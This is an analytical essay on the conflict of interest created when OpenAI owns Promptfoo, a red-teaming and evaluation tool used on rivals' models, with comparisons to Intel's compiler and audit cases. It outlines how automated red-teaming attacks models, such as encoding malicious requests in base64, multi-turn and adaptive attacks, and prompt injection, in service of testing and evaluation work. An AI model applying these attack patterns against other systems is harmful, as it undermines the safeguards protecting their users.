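# Conflicts of interest when an AI developer owns the evaluation and red-teaming tools its competitors' models are tested with

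## What evaluation and red-teaming tools do, and who owns them

Companies that build products on large language models, such as a bank's help desk or a coding assistant, test those products before release and after each change. Evaluation tools automate most of this work by sending test inputs to a model or application, called the target, and scoring the responses. Red-teaming is testing that simulates attacks or misuse to find weaknesses before others do. Much of the software is free, and most of it works with models from many companies.

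Several widely used evaluation and red-teaming tools belong to companies that train and sell their own models. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a start-up whose tool tests models from both OpenAI and its competitors. The purchase gave OpenAI influence over how other people test its rivals. The extent of that influence depends on which decisions the tool's maker takes and which it leaves to the user. The easiest way to find out is to follow a single test run.

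### One red-team run

Suppose a travel agency wants to test its chatbot with Promptfoo, an example that Promptfoo's *Getting started* guide also uses. An employee starts the setup program and explains in a web form that the chatbot's users are anonymous budget travellers who should learn nothing about other customers or staff. The user alone is responsible for this description, which Promptfoo uses both to write attacks that fit the application and to grade the chatbot's answers, so a careless description weakens both the attacks and the grading.

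The employee then connects the tool to the target using code called an integration. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture* page, the tool supports over 30 types of target, including web addresses, browser sessions and models called directly from a provider such as OpenAI. The maker's first decision is which companies' models get a ready-made integration and how well to keep it up to date with new features. Users whose model has none can write their own in Python or JavaScript, but this takes time.

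The next step is choosing the attacks. Promptfoo divides its attack library into plugins, each of which produces malicious inputs for one type of weakness, and strategies, which apply an attack pattern to those inputs. A plugin might produce a request for another customer's booking. A strategy might then encode the request in base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of characters, or spread it over several turns of conversation. The user selects the plugins to run, but the tool's maker decides which ones are on the list and what runs if the user has no preference. Promptfoo advises users, "if in doubt, stick with 'Default'". Its *Red team Configuration* reference gives the other defaults, which are five tests per plugin, all in English, with three strategies switched on.

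A model separate from the target writes the attacks. By default, it is OpenAI's GPT-5. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* page, Promptfoo's servers generate the attacks for a user who has neither an OpenAI key nor a usable ChatGPT login. With a key, most of the generation runs through the user's own OpenAI account, and the user can also choose another company's model. Some parts of the library, including the plugins for harmful content, bias, medicine and finance and several security attacks, run only on Promptfoo's servers unless the customer buys the enterprise version and installs it on its own machines. Promptfoo also caps the number of probes a user may run, regardless of whose model writes them.

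The tool sends the attacks from the user's own machine. With the adaptive strategies, if an attack fails, the tool uses the target's reply to write a follow-up, and it continues until it finds a weakness or reaches a maximum number of attempts. The target passes if no attack succeeds within that limit, so the result depends partly on the limit and on the skill of the attacking model.

Another model, the grader, marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Promptfoo supplies the grading criteria and a default grader, so its maker's idea of a safe answer applies unless the user overrides it. The user can do so with written guidance or with sample answers already marked as passes or failures. The guidance might say, for instance, that a financial chatbot may discuss funds by name and fails only if it gives specific investment advice.

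The run produces a report that lists the weaknesses by category, rates their severity, shows the exchanges that exposed them and suggests remedies. The tool can sort the findings under outside frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and the lists of common weaknesses kept by OWASP, a security nonprofit. A security team may read every exchange in the report, but a buyer who sees only the summary relies on decisions about coverage, attack strength and grading that the travel agency may never have examined.

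Promptfoo is not unusual in this, since someone has to write a tool's defaults. The client's code is open, so a determined user can inspect and replace most of what the maker chose, except the parts on the maker's servers.

### Tools, benchmarks, evaluators and auditors

People often use "benchmark" and "tool" loosely, but owning one is different from owning the other. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and a tool is the software that runs it. Promptfoo, for example, includes plugins built on HarmBench and CyberSecEval, two published collections of harmful or adversarial prompts, so its users run benchmarks that other people made. A fixed set gives every model the same questions. A tool can also generate new attacks for each application, and these can differ between runs, which helps find weaknesses but makes it harder to compare two companies' models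 fairly.

The separation is clearest in *Inspect*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of questions and expected answers, a "solver" that puts each question to the model, and a "scorer" that marks the result. One introductory example is the Sally-Anne test, a psychological test of whether someone can infer that another person holds a false belief. Each sample is a short story in which people enter and leave rooms and one of them moves an object, followed by a question such as where a certain person will look for it. The questions are the same for every model. To switch from an OpenAI model to one from its rival Anthropic, the user changes the model's name in the command and supplies an Anthropic access key.

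An evaluator is an organisation, such as METR or Apollo Research, that runs tests and interprets the results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named both among the outside groups that would assess its models from within the company, under a protocol that includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. An independent evaluator can still depend on somebody else's software. METR called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations in a statement that the UK AI Security Institute published, and has built its own testing platform on Inspect. Rules about an evaluator's conflicts of interest do not by themselves cover the owner of the software it uses.

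A red-team report presents the user's own test results, even when its headings come from the AI Act or an ISO standard. It is not formal assurance, which is an auditor's signed conclusion that a company or system meets a stated standard.

### The Promptfoo purchase

Ian Webster, who led the language-model engineering team at the chat service Discord, wrote Promptfoo on nights and weekends after finding that existing security software could not test for the ways AI products fail, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. He and Michael D'Angelo, previously head of machine learning at an identity-verification firm, founded the company in July 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It raised $5 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and then, in July 2025, $18.4 million in a round led by Insight Partners.

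OpenAI announced the agreement on 9 March 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the parties had not disclosed terms, so the price is unknown. Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, gives a valuation of $86 million after the 2025 funding round, citing the data firm PitchBook. Promptfoo had 23 staff.

Promptfoo's reach was much larger. Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* reports that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, with 130,000 active each month, as had teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue. These are the company's own numbers. A quarter of the Fortune 500 is 125 companies, but a team that relies on a free tool need not be a paying customer. In mid-2025 Promptfoo had claimed a little over 30 Fortune 500 companies as customers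 for its paid platform.

Promptfoo's users included OpenAI's competitors, which had adopted the tool when no model developer owned it. The Next Web, citing Promptfoo's website, reported that teams at Anthropic and Google used it. After the sale, the project's page on GitHub, where it publishes its code, still carried the line ["Used by OpenAI and Anthropic"]. How heavily those teams relied on the tool is not public.

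OpenAI bought Promptfoo and planned to integrate its technology into Frontier, the platform OpenAI had launched a month earlier for companies that build and run AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). These agents carry out tasks in a firm's databases and internal software as well as answering questions. Frontier would have automated red-teaming built in, along with reports that help customers meet their compliance duties. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) quoted an analyst at The Futurum Group, who said that buyers now demand this kind of testing before they give agents access to working systems, and that a vendor that cannot offer it will lose sales.

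Neither announcement gave a closing date, and both made the sale subject to "customary closing conditions". The sale had probably closed by 16 March 2026, though the evidence is a notice to users and not a legal record. Promptfoo put the notice, dated 16 March, on the project's front page, and it says "Promptfoo has joined OpenAI". A later version of the page calls Promptfoo "now part of OpenAI".

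OpenAI has since made Promptfoo its standard recommendation. In June 2026 it directed users of its Evals product, which it was winding down, to Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide recommends the open-source tool to developers and offers large customers a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming. OpenAI therefore sells both models and red-teaming services, and steers the open-source project that tests those models.

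### What OpenAI and Promptfoo's founders promised

The two announcements differ on support for other developers' models. Webster and D'Angelo promised to maintain the open-source suite as a tool "for any AI model or application" and said it "will continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the two companies would "continue building the open-source project" while advancing the enterprise features within Frontier. It did not mention other developers' models or commit to keeping the tool working equally well with them.

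The omission is weak evidence of intent, because the announcement was addressed to prospective Frontier customers and a project can hardly continue as it was without its integrations. Still, the explicit promise about rival models came from the sellers, who were about to become employees of the buyer. After the sale, Promptfoo's GitHub profile repeated the promise in slightly different words: "we will continue supporting multiple providers and models". This version carries more weight because Promptfoo was by then part of OpenAI, but its wording is weaker, since "multiple" requires less than "a diverse range". Neither phrase specifies how quickly a competitor's new model will get an integration or which of its features the tool will cover.

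The basic promise has been kept so far. In October 2026, the documentation still showed users how to use an Anthropic model for grading.

The other commitment was to keep Promptfoo under the MIT licence, which it still uses. The licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the published code, so users can keep the version they already have. It does not oblige OpenAI to maintain the code, accept outside contributions or keep the hosted servers running, and the published code does not include the plugins that exist only on those servers.

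### Who controls the other tools

Promptfoo is the one prominent case of a developer buying a tool that its competitors' staff already used. Other developers mostly built theirs. Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, a red-teaming toolkit, in February 2024, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* page credits the company's AI Red Team and outside contributors. Its parts roughly match Promptfoo's: targets, attacks, "converters" that rework a prompt, and scorers, all designed to be swappable. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, chose PyRIT for a study partly because other model developers use it extensively. NVIDIA's *garak*, a scanner that probes models for weaknesses such as data leakage and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), is, like PyRIT, developed by both company staff and volunteers.

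| Tool | What it is | Who controls it | Does the controller develop models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Evaluation and red-teaming tool | OpenAI, since March 2026 | Yes |
| PyRIT | Red-teaming toolkit | Microsoft | Yes |
| garak | Vulnerability scanner for language models | NVIDIA | Yes, though its main business is chips |
| Purple Llama | Collection of safety tools and benchmarks, including CyberSecEval | Meta | Yes |
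| Inspect | General evaluation framework | UK AI Security Institute, with ties to Meridian Labs | No |
| Petri | Tests in which one model probes another for deception and similar behaviour | Meridian Labs, formerly Anthropic | No |

It is unclear whether the UK AI Security Institute or Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, controls Inspect. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September 2026, lists the Institute as author. But JJ Allaire, who created the framework, is a founder at Meridian, and Anthropic counted Inspect among Meridian's tools when it handed Petri over to the nonprofit. Neither the Institute nor Meridian sells a model, so the ambiguity matters less than it would between competing model developers.

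## What makes ownership a conflict of interest

OpenAI sells models and controls a tool that other companies use to test its competitors' models. That is a conflict of interest even if OpenAI never slants the tool, because the term describes a company's situation rather than its conduct.

### A risk to judgment

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers often have financial ties to drug companies. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson analysed the problem in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), and a committee of the US Institute of Medicine later built on his work. The committee's *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, published by the National Academies, says a conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about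 a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study. Secondary interests include money, promotion and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

The primary interest in testing is an accurate result, whichever company's model the user tests. A developer that owns the testing tool also has a secondary interest in selling its own models.

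The philosopher Michael Davis puts more weight on whom the judgment serves. In *Conflict of Interest*, he describes an interest that tends to interfere with a person's "proper exercise of his judgement in another's behalf". Davis and Johnston compare lawyers, accountants, architects and engineers in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*. They argue that people need these professionals for their judgment, and that a conflict makes that judgment "unreliable just when reliability is needed".

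It is debatable whether a software maker exercises judgment on anyone's behalf, since Promptfoo, unlike a lawyer acting for a client, publishes free code under a licence that disclaims any warranty. But a travel agency that accepts Promptfoo's default attacks and grading criteria relies on the maker to know which attacks matter and what a safe answer looks like. A security team that writes its own attacks and grades the answers itself relies on the maker much less. The conflict is therefore most serious for the users who know least about testing, who are also the least likely to notice it.

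A conflict of interest is different from both bias and misconduct. Bias is a distortion in the results, and it can arise without any conflict. For example, a volunteer who knows only OpenAI's interface might write a tool that handles every other company's models badly. Misconduct is an act, such as altering a score to win a sale, and the National Academies treat it as a separate offence that needs its own procedures. Davis and Johnston point out that lawyers regularly run into conflicts, and the legal profession censures only those who take on the client without dealing with the conflict.

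Some policies also tell people to avoid the "appearance" of a conflict. The committee thinks this phrase causes confusion. Outsiders can't see motives, so they always have to judge a conflict from the circumstances. A separate category of apparent conflicts also invites accusations from people who know little about the case. OpenAI's control of Promptfoo doesn't belong in that category, because both companies announced the sale.

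The committee gives several reasons why it doesn't work to judge people by their decisions and not their finances, as those accused of a conflict often ask. Many of those who depend on a decision can't assess it, those who can may do so only after the damage is done, and many decisions are close calls with respectable arguments on each side. Choosing the attacks for a default test is this kind of close call, because a maintainer could defend dozens of different selections, and some would suit the owner's models better than others.

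### Testing oneself, taking money to test, and owning the test

A developer that tests its own model also decides what to publish and gains from a good score. This conflict of interest is strong but obvious, because anyone who reads OpenAI's results for an OpenAI model knows who produced them and can discount them.

An outside evaluator paid by a developer has no model to sell, but it may want another contract and could lose it by writing a harsh report. How much this matters depends largely on the terms, such as whether the developer can block publication.

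The owner of a testing tool can influence tests it takes no part in, because it supplies the default settings, attacks and grading criteria to everyone who uses the tool. One decision can therefore affect thousands of tests, including tests of competitors' models. Someone reading a test report may not know who owns the tool. If a security firm with no ties to any developer tests an Anthropic model, its report looks independent of OpenAI, even if an OpenAI employee wrote the grading criteria. Hiring independent testers therefore helps with the other two conflicts but not with this one.

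### The argument and its weak points

The case for treating ownership as a serious conflict rests on four premises:

1. The owner gains when its models compare well with competitors' models.
2. The owner makes choices about the tool that users cannot easily see.
3. The tool's results affect purchases or safety decisions.
4. Interests of this kind tend to move results, even when everyone acts in good faith.

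A developer gains when a comparison favors its models. It is less clear that it gains from a slanted tool, because it needs a sound one to test its own products. If Promptfoo misses an attack on an agent in Frontier, OpenAI's customers suffer, so there is good reason to expect OpenAI to maintain the attacks that threaten its own models. This gives little assurance that the tool will work well with Anthropic's or Google's models, since OpenAI loses nothing directly when a test mishandles a competitor's new feature.

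The owner's needs could even distort results against the owner. Engineers who mostly attack OpenAI's models will get better at breaking them, but their attacks may then work less well on competitors' models, which would look safer than they are. The first premise is therefore a reason to expect uneven testing, but it doesn't show which company the unevenness favours.

Users can read Promptfoo's code, apart from what runs only on its servers, but the code doesn't show which attacks the maintainers considered and left out. The National Academies make a similar point about clinical trials, in which the lead researcher makes countless small and often hidden decisions about which patients to admit, what to count as a side effect and how to analyse the data. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they give the researcher many opportunities to favour an interest.

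The third premise has the least evidence. Most people who run a red-teaming tool are testing their own application, and they have usually chosen a model already. If the travel agency's chatbot fails, the agency will probably rewrite its instructions or restrict its access to data, and a slanted test would waste some of its work. But companies also rerun their tests when they consider a new model, and a slant could then affect which one they buy. If buyers of AI agents now insist on such testing, as the Futurum analyst said, the results matter commercially. It is unknown how often a company has chosen between two developers' models based on a Promptfoo result. The risk to safety doesn't depend on such comparisons, because a company that trusts a weak test may release an unsafe product whichever model it uses.

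The fourth premise makes this an argument about conflicts of interest, not dishonesty. The National Academies cite social science research suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions, sometimes without the recipient noticing. A salary and shares in the company are worth much more than a small gift. An engineer at OpenAI might sincerely believe that an attack OpenAI's models handle badly is unrealistic, and leave it out of the defaults for that reason.

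The first of two good objections to this premise is that a slant would be bad business. Promptfoo is useful to OpenAI partly because people trust it, and users could leave for another tool if someone convincingly exposed a slant even once. This should deter crude manipulation, such as instructing a grader to favour OpenAI's answers. It is a weaker deterrent against small differences that have an innocent explanation, and it depends on users being able to find the slant and having another tool to switch to.

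The other objection is that developers do publish results that are bad for them. In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compared the models' work with that of human experts, without knowing who had produced each piece, and rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 above OpenAI's own GPT-5. OpenAI reported this result and added that Claude did especially well on presentation, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy.

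OpenAI's GDPval shows that a developer's tests don't always favour the developer, but it is weaker evidence about tools. Human professionals did the grading, which left OpenAI less room to influence the scores than an automated grader would. OpenAI also chose to publish, and outsiders can't know how many unfavourable results developers have withheld. A company gets credit for being candid about a published benchmark, but probably nobody will notice if a tool's maintainer lets a competitor's integration fall out of date.

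None of this shows how strong the effect of an interest is in practice. Three cases from other industries give some idea.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best measurements come from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random.

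| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Nobody verified the readings | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay in the second year |

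Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent engineers to a random sample of plants under the old system to compare the auditors' numbers with the actual pollution. In a summary of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors under the old system found 7% of plants in breach of the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. The auditors reported readings just below the limit for nearly three-quarters of the plants, when only 19% were actually in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of their audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

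The new system made false reports of this kind 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. The plants then cut their emissions, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted the reform in January 2015.

The old system already had rules for auditors. Duflo and colleagues describe auditors who had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and risked losing their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers before the study that the audits were unreliable.

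The experiment shows that an auditor's interest can badly distort even a measurement as concrete as the amount of dust in a chimney. It doesn't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced the new rules together, though some non-experimental evidence suggests that the extra pay for accuracy helped. It is also poor evidence for the fourth premise, which is about people who are trying to be fair. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors had probably skipped some of the measurements and made up the numbers, which is close to fraud.

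The Gujarat case is a much closer parallel to an evaluator paid by a developer than to the owner of a tool. A factory in OpenAI's position would make the measuring instruments for all the other factories. The Gujarat finding that still applies is that a bigger interest is likely to produce a bigger distortion. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

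### Intel's compiler

Intel's case is much closer to tool ownership. Intel makes processors and also a compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Software companies used the compiler to build products that ran on Intel's chips and on those of its competitors, AMD and VIA.

The computer scientist Agner Fog explained how the compiler favored Intel's chips. It could produce several versions of the same code, each suited to chips with certain features. When the program ran, a component called a dispatcher picked a version based on the chip's features and its manufacturer's name. Intel's chips ran the best version they could handle, while other chips usually ran a much slower one, even if they had the same features.

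In *Intel's "cripple AMD" function*, Agner Fog recalls showing in 2010 that software built with Intel's tools ran faster on a VIA chip when he changed the chip's name to Intel's, which VIA's processors allowed. Even AMD's own software was affected. AMD had used an Intel compiler to build one version of a library of mathematical functions it published for its customers, and that version contained the same dispatcher. When Fog ran the library on a processor that falsely identified itself as Intel's, three functions sped up by 6%, 8% and 15%. He chose these as some of the most marked results, so the average effect on the library was presumably smaller.

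The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, filed a complaint against Intel in December 2009 that covered Intel's compiler, among many other issues. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010) traces the problem to a version of the compiler that Intel introduced in 2003, shortly before AMD released Opteron, a processor that matched or beat Intel's own. According to the complaint, developers didn't know about the change, and customers blamed AMD's chips for the slower software.

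The problem then spread to benchmarks, because several benchmarking organisations used programs built with Intel's compiler to test processors. The FTC alleged that Intel hadn't told them how the compiler treated other companies' chips. The results overstated Intel's performance, and Intel advertised them as realistic. The benchmarking organisations didn't have to favour Intel to produce these results, because using its compiler was enough.

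Intel settled without admitting that it had broken the law or accepting the alleged facts, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 29 October 2010. The order did not require Intel's compiler to treat all chips equally, but Intel had to tell customers where it didn't. Intel also had to set aside up to $10 million for customers who had relied on its claims and wanted to rebuild their software with another compiler, and add a notice to its performance claims that the software used in performance tests "may have been optimized for performance only on Intel microprocessors". These duties ended in October 2020.

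Several features of this case match Promptfoo's situation. A company supplied a widely used tool, the tool handled competitors' products differently, and independent organisations passed the effect on to their readers. The case also seems to weaken the reputational objection to the fourth premise. The FTC's complaint came more than six years after the new compiler, and Agner Fog noted that Intel's function libraries often had no good alternatives, so even a developer who knew about the dispatcher might have kept using them.

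Intel's compiler differs from a red-teaming tool because a compiler builds software and only indirectly affects a test, while a red-teaming tool produces the result itself. Intel's customers also received finished machine code, which is far harder to read than Promptfoo's public client. The FTC alleged that Intel had intentionally misrepresented the cause of the slower performance, but an engineer at Intel might have put Intel's chips first because the company knew and supported them. The settlement left Intel's motives in dispute, though the software was equally slow for users in either case.

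Fog's method is also a limited guide to intent. javy_tahu's *PCMark Memory Benchmark Favors GenuineIntel*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, relayed an Ars Technica test of PCMark, a benchmark from a different company, Futuremark. A VIA chip's memory score rose by 10% when the chip was identified as AMD's and by 47% when it was identified as Intel's, and nobody had yet explained why. Such a result shows bias in the benchmark, but not who caused it or whether it was intentional.

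### The resignations from BAPCo

The notice that the FTC drafted for Intel gave SYSmark as an example of a performance test. SYSmark measures how fast a computer runs office software. BAPCo, a consortium of hardware companies that included Intel and AMD, publishes it. In June 2011, two weeks after BAPCo released SYSmark 2012, AMD resigned from the consortium and refused to endorse the new version.

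AMD objected to what the benchmark measured. HotHardware's *AMD Gives BAPCo the Bird, Chirps About Unfair SYSMark 2012 Benchmark* quotes a blog post by AMD's marketing chief, Nigel Dessau, who wrote that the chosen tasks were unrepresentative and "favor our competitor's designs". He also estimated that misleading results had led governments to overspend by about $8 billion. TechSpot's *AMD, VIA, Nvidia quit benchmark group due to Intel bias* reports his more specific claim that much of the score came from a few operations ordinary users seldom perform, including text recognition and file compression.

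BAPCo disputed nearly all of this. It said each member had one vote and AMD had voted for over 80% of the development milestones, according to Softpedia's *AMD, Nvidia and VIA Quit BAPCo, Call SYSmark 2012 Biased*. It also said it had supported every proposal AMD made for the benchmark, as Neowin's *AMD and Nvidia depart SySMark PC benchmark group* reports. Dessau said BAPCo had once threatened to expel AMD, but BAPCo denied this in a statement quoted in CDRinfo's *AMD Will Not Endorse BAPCo's SYSmark 2012 Benchmark, BAPCo Responds*.

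Nvidia and VIA left at about the same time. VIA said the tests did not reflect real use. AnandTech's *AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns* (2011) reports that Nvidia gave no reason, but APH Networks' *Nvidia, Via Technologies Confirm Quitting BAPCo* (2011) attributes both departures to a scoring system that ignored the graphics card. If so, the critics had interests of their own, since AMD and Nvidia both sold graphics processors and would have benefited from a benchmark that gave graphics more weight.

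The SYSmark case is weak evidence of a slant. Fog could change the name on a chip, keep everything else the same and measure the difference. Nobody could do that here, because the dispute was over which tasks belonged in the test, and that depends on what one thinks people do with their computers. BAPCo's members chose the tasks by vote, and companies with opposite interests never agreed on whether the choice was fair.

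BAPCo resembles an AI testing tool mainly because both require judgments that no outside fact can settle. The maintainers of a red-teaming tool have to decide which attacks are realistic and how much each should count. But Intel was one member of a consortium, and AMD could argue, vote and resign in public. Anthropic and Google have no vote on Promptfoo's defaults, and if their staff stopped using the tool, other users might never find out.

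### Three hard cases

Full ownership of a popular tool is easy to judge, but other cases are a matter of degree, for which the National Academies offer criteria. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and deeper, and the person has more discretion. The possible harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decisions affect and whether anyone independent reviews them.

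If the owner's model scores worst on the owner's own tool, that is some evidence against rigging, but it doesn't show that the results are accurate. Suppose the owner's model fails 30 of 100 attacks and a competitor's fails 20, while a neutral tool would have found 40 failures in the owner's model and 20 in the competitor's. The owner's model comes last on both tools, but the owner's tool misses a quarter of that model's failures. The owner's model may also score worst because the engineers developed their attacks against it and never adapted them to other models.

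The conflict exists however the owner's model scores, because the owner controls a test that both its own model and its competitors' models take. It may become more severe after a bad result, because the owner has more to gain from changing the test. What the owner does over the next few releases would be more informative than the ranking. The low score has been useful if the owner improves its model and leaves the test alone, but if the owner drops the attacks its model failed, users should want to know why.

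Suppose a developer buys a 10% stake in a testing company and takes no seat on its board. It can't give the company orders, so strictly speaking it doesn't own the tool. The conflict lies with the company's managers, who may want to please their investor, and its strength depends on how much they need the money. The committee recommends measuring a financial interest against the recipient's income or budget, and by that standard a modest sum can matter a lot. A $5 million investment would have been about a fifth of the $23.4 million that Promptfoo raised before its sale, but a trivial expense for OpenAI.

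A fixed threshold, such as 20% or 50% of the shares, would therefore miss some of the worst cases. Founders who hope the investor will buy the company have a reason to avoid embarrassing it, however small its stake. A small shareholder might also run the tool's servers or employ its main developers, and would then have much of an owner's control. A stake without any of this is a mild conflict, and disclosure may be enough to deal with it.

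A developer can give its tool to an independent nonprofit, as Anthropic did with Petri. This ends the developer's authority over the tool, but if the developer then funds the nonprofit, the nonprofit is in much the same position as an evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract. The Gujarat reform removed this kind of dependence by paying auditors from a central pool, at a fee the plants could not change.

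The terms of funding matter as much as the amount. The National Academies consider long-term funding a greater risk than a single grant. A steward that has already received five years' funding with no conditions can publish an unwelcome result without risking its budget, unlike one that has to ask the donor for more each year. Funding from several competing developers also helps, because no single one can then close the project by leaving.

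Treating every donation as disqualifying would be a mistake. Fung and Thompson, writing about public officials, point out that conflict rules can miss cases that deserve regulation and can also forbid arrangements that do little harm. Free testing tools have few sources of income, and model developers are among the organisations with the most money and relevant expertise. Banning their donations could leave a tool with nobody to maintain it, and its users would keep testing new models with old attacks.

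## Which models and which attacks get tested

Promptfoo's maintainers now work for OpenAI. The models they support and the attacks they supply influence test results before anyone grades an answer.

### What it takes to support a model

An integration has to handle the developer's own format for requests, settings and replies, which new models often change. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro works only through the newer of OpenAI's two main interfaces, so LiteLLM, a program that gives software a single interface to hundreds of models, has to translate requests written for the older one. A testing tool also has to support a model's features to test them. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* lists such features for the GPT-5.5 models, including calling several tools at once, searching the web and reading images and PDF files.

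Reasoning settings and tool use matter most for red-teaming. Reasoning settings control how much a model reasons before it answers, so a red-teaming tool that can't change them may test a version of the model that no customer uses. Tool use lets a model search a database, run code or send a message. Attacks on agents usually target these actions, so a test that checks only the model's text will miss much of the danger.

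Tools whose makers sell no models of their own give some idea of how quickly support for a new model normally arrives. LiteLLM announced "Day 0" support for GPT-5.5 on 24 April 2026 and for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. *OpenAI GPT-5.1 support* (Hassieb, 2025) announced "day 1 support" for that model in Langfuse, a tool for monitoring and evaluating AI applications, including its use as a grader. PromptLayer, a service for managing prompts, added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 September 2026, six days after Google released it. A delay of a few days is therefore ordinary. A tool that repeatedly supported its owner's models on launch day and competitors' models weeks later would be more suspicious.

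Promptfoo users can often test a new model without waiting, by entering its name in the existing integration or writing their own integration. Most readers of a published benchmark have to wait for the operator to add the model. Android Developers' *Changelog* shows that Google added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to its Android benchmark on 8 July 2026, four weeks after the model's release. Google added models from four Chinese developers on the same day, so the delay looks more like the result of a publishing schedule than special treatment of Anthropic.

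A missing model is weak evidence for the same reason. SPLX, a red-teaming company, lists 12 newly benchmarked or retested models in *April 2026* (2026). They came from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and the Chinese developer of GLM, but not from OpenAI. If Anthropic or Google had published that list, OpenAI's absence would have looked deliberate.

### Promptfoo's support for competitors

Before the sale, Promptfoo was quick to support models from OpenAI's competitors. Its notes for version 0.119.12 (2025) are dated 24 November 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and list support for the model through Anthropic, Google and Amazon. The notes for version 0.119.14 (2025), dated a week later, list support for two OpenAI products, ChatKit and the software kit for the Codex coding agent, and new options for Anthropic's equivalent kit for building agents.

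Even before OpenAI owned Promptfoo, the tool's maintainers gave OpenAI's products somewhat more attention. OpenAI's products appear in all seven monthly summaries in Promptfoo's *Release Notes* from July 2025 to January 2026, while Anthropic's and Google's each appear in at least five. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of promptfoo* shows that the maintainers also made GPT-5 the default for new users in 2025, in the same version that added default settings for Google's models. The obvious explanation is that many of Promptfoo's users were OpenAI customers.

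The monthly summaries end before the purchase, so they can't show whether support for competitors slowed afterwards. Development of Promptfoo continued, and Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source packages, recorded version 0.121.13 on 28 May 2026. A better test would use the full release history on GitHub to count the days between each model's launch and the first Promptfoo version that supported it, separately for each developer. It would need the months before March 2026 as a baseline, because OpenAI's products already had a small lead.

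In November 2026, eight months after the purchase, Promptfoo's *Anthropic* documentation page listed 18 current Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5. It covered all five of Claude's effort settings and several versions of Anthropic's web search tool, and explained how Promptfoo records a refusal by Anthropic's safety filters. This work makes it unlikely that Promptfoo's new owner wanted to neglect its competitor's integration.

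Promptfoo's *LLM Providers* has eight rows for OpenAI products, three for Google's and two for Anthropic's. Five of the OpenAI rows, including a voice product and a service that hosts agents, cover products that the monthly summaries up to January 2026 don't mention. Anthropic gained no new row over the same period. The difference partly reflects how the companies package their products, because all 18 Claude models share one row. Comparing how the tool handles the same feature in two companies' models is a better test of fairness.

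One such difference is the limit on the length of a model's output. The limit is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and covers the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Promptfoo's default limit is 2,048 tokens for a Claude model that reasons before answering. According to its *OpenAI* page, Promptfoo sets no limit for OpenAI's reasoning models. If Claude uses 1,900 tokens on reasoning, it has 148 left for the answer, and Promptfoo may grade an incomplete one.

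An incomplete answer will often fail a quality test, which makes Claude look worse. In a red-teaming test, the limit could cut Claude off before it gets to the harmful part, which makes it look safer. The difference has an innocent explanation, because Anthropic's interface requires every request to include a limit and OpenAI's doesn't, so Promptfoo's maintainers had to choose a number for Claude but not for OpenAI's models. Promptfoo's OpenAI page also advises users to set the limit themselves when they compare models. Users who accept the defaults will still test the two companies' models under different conditions.

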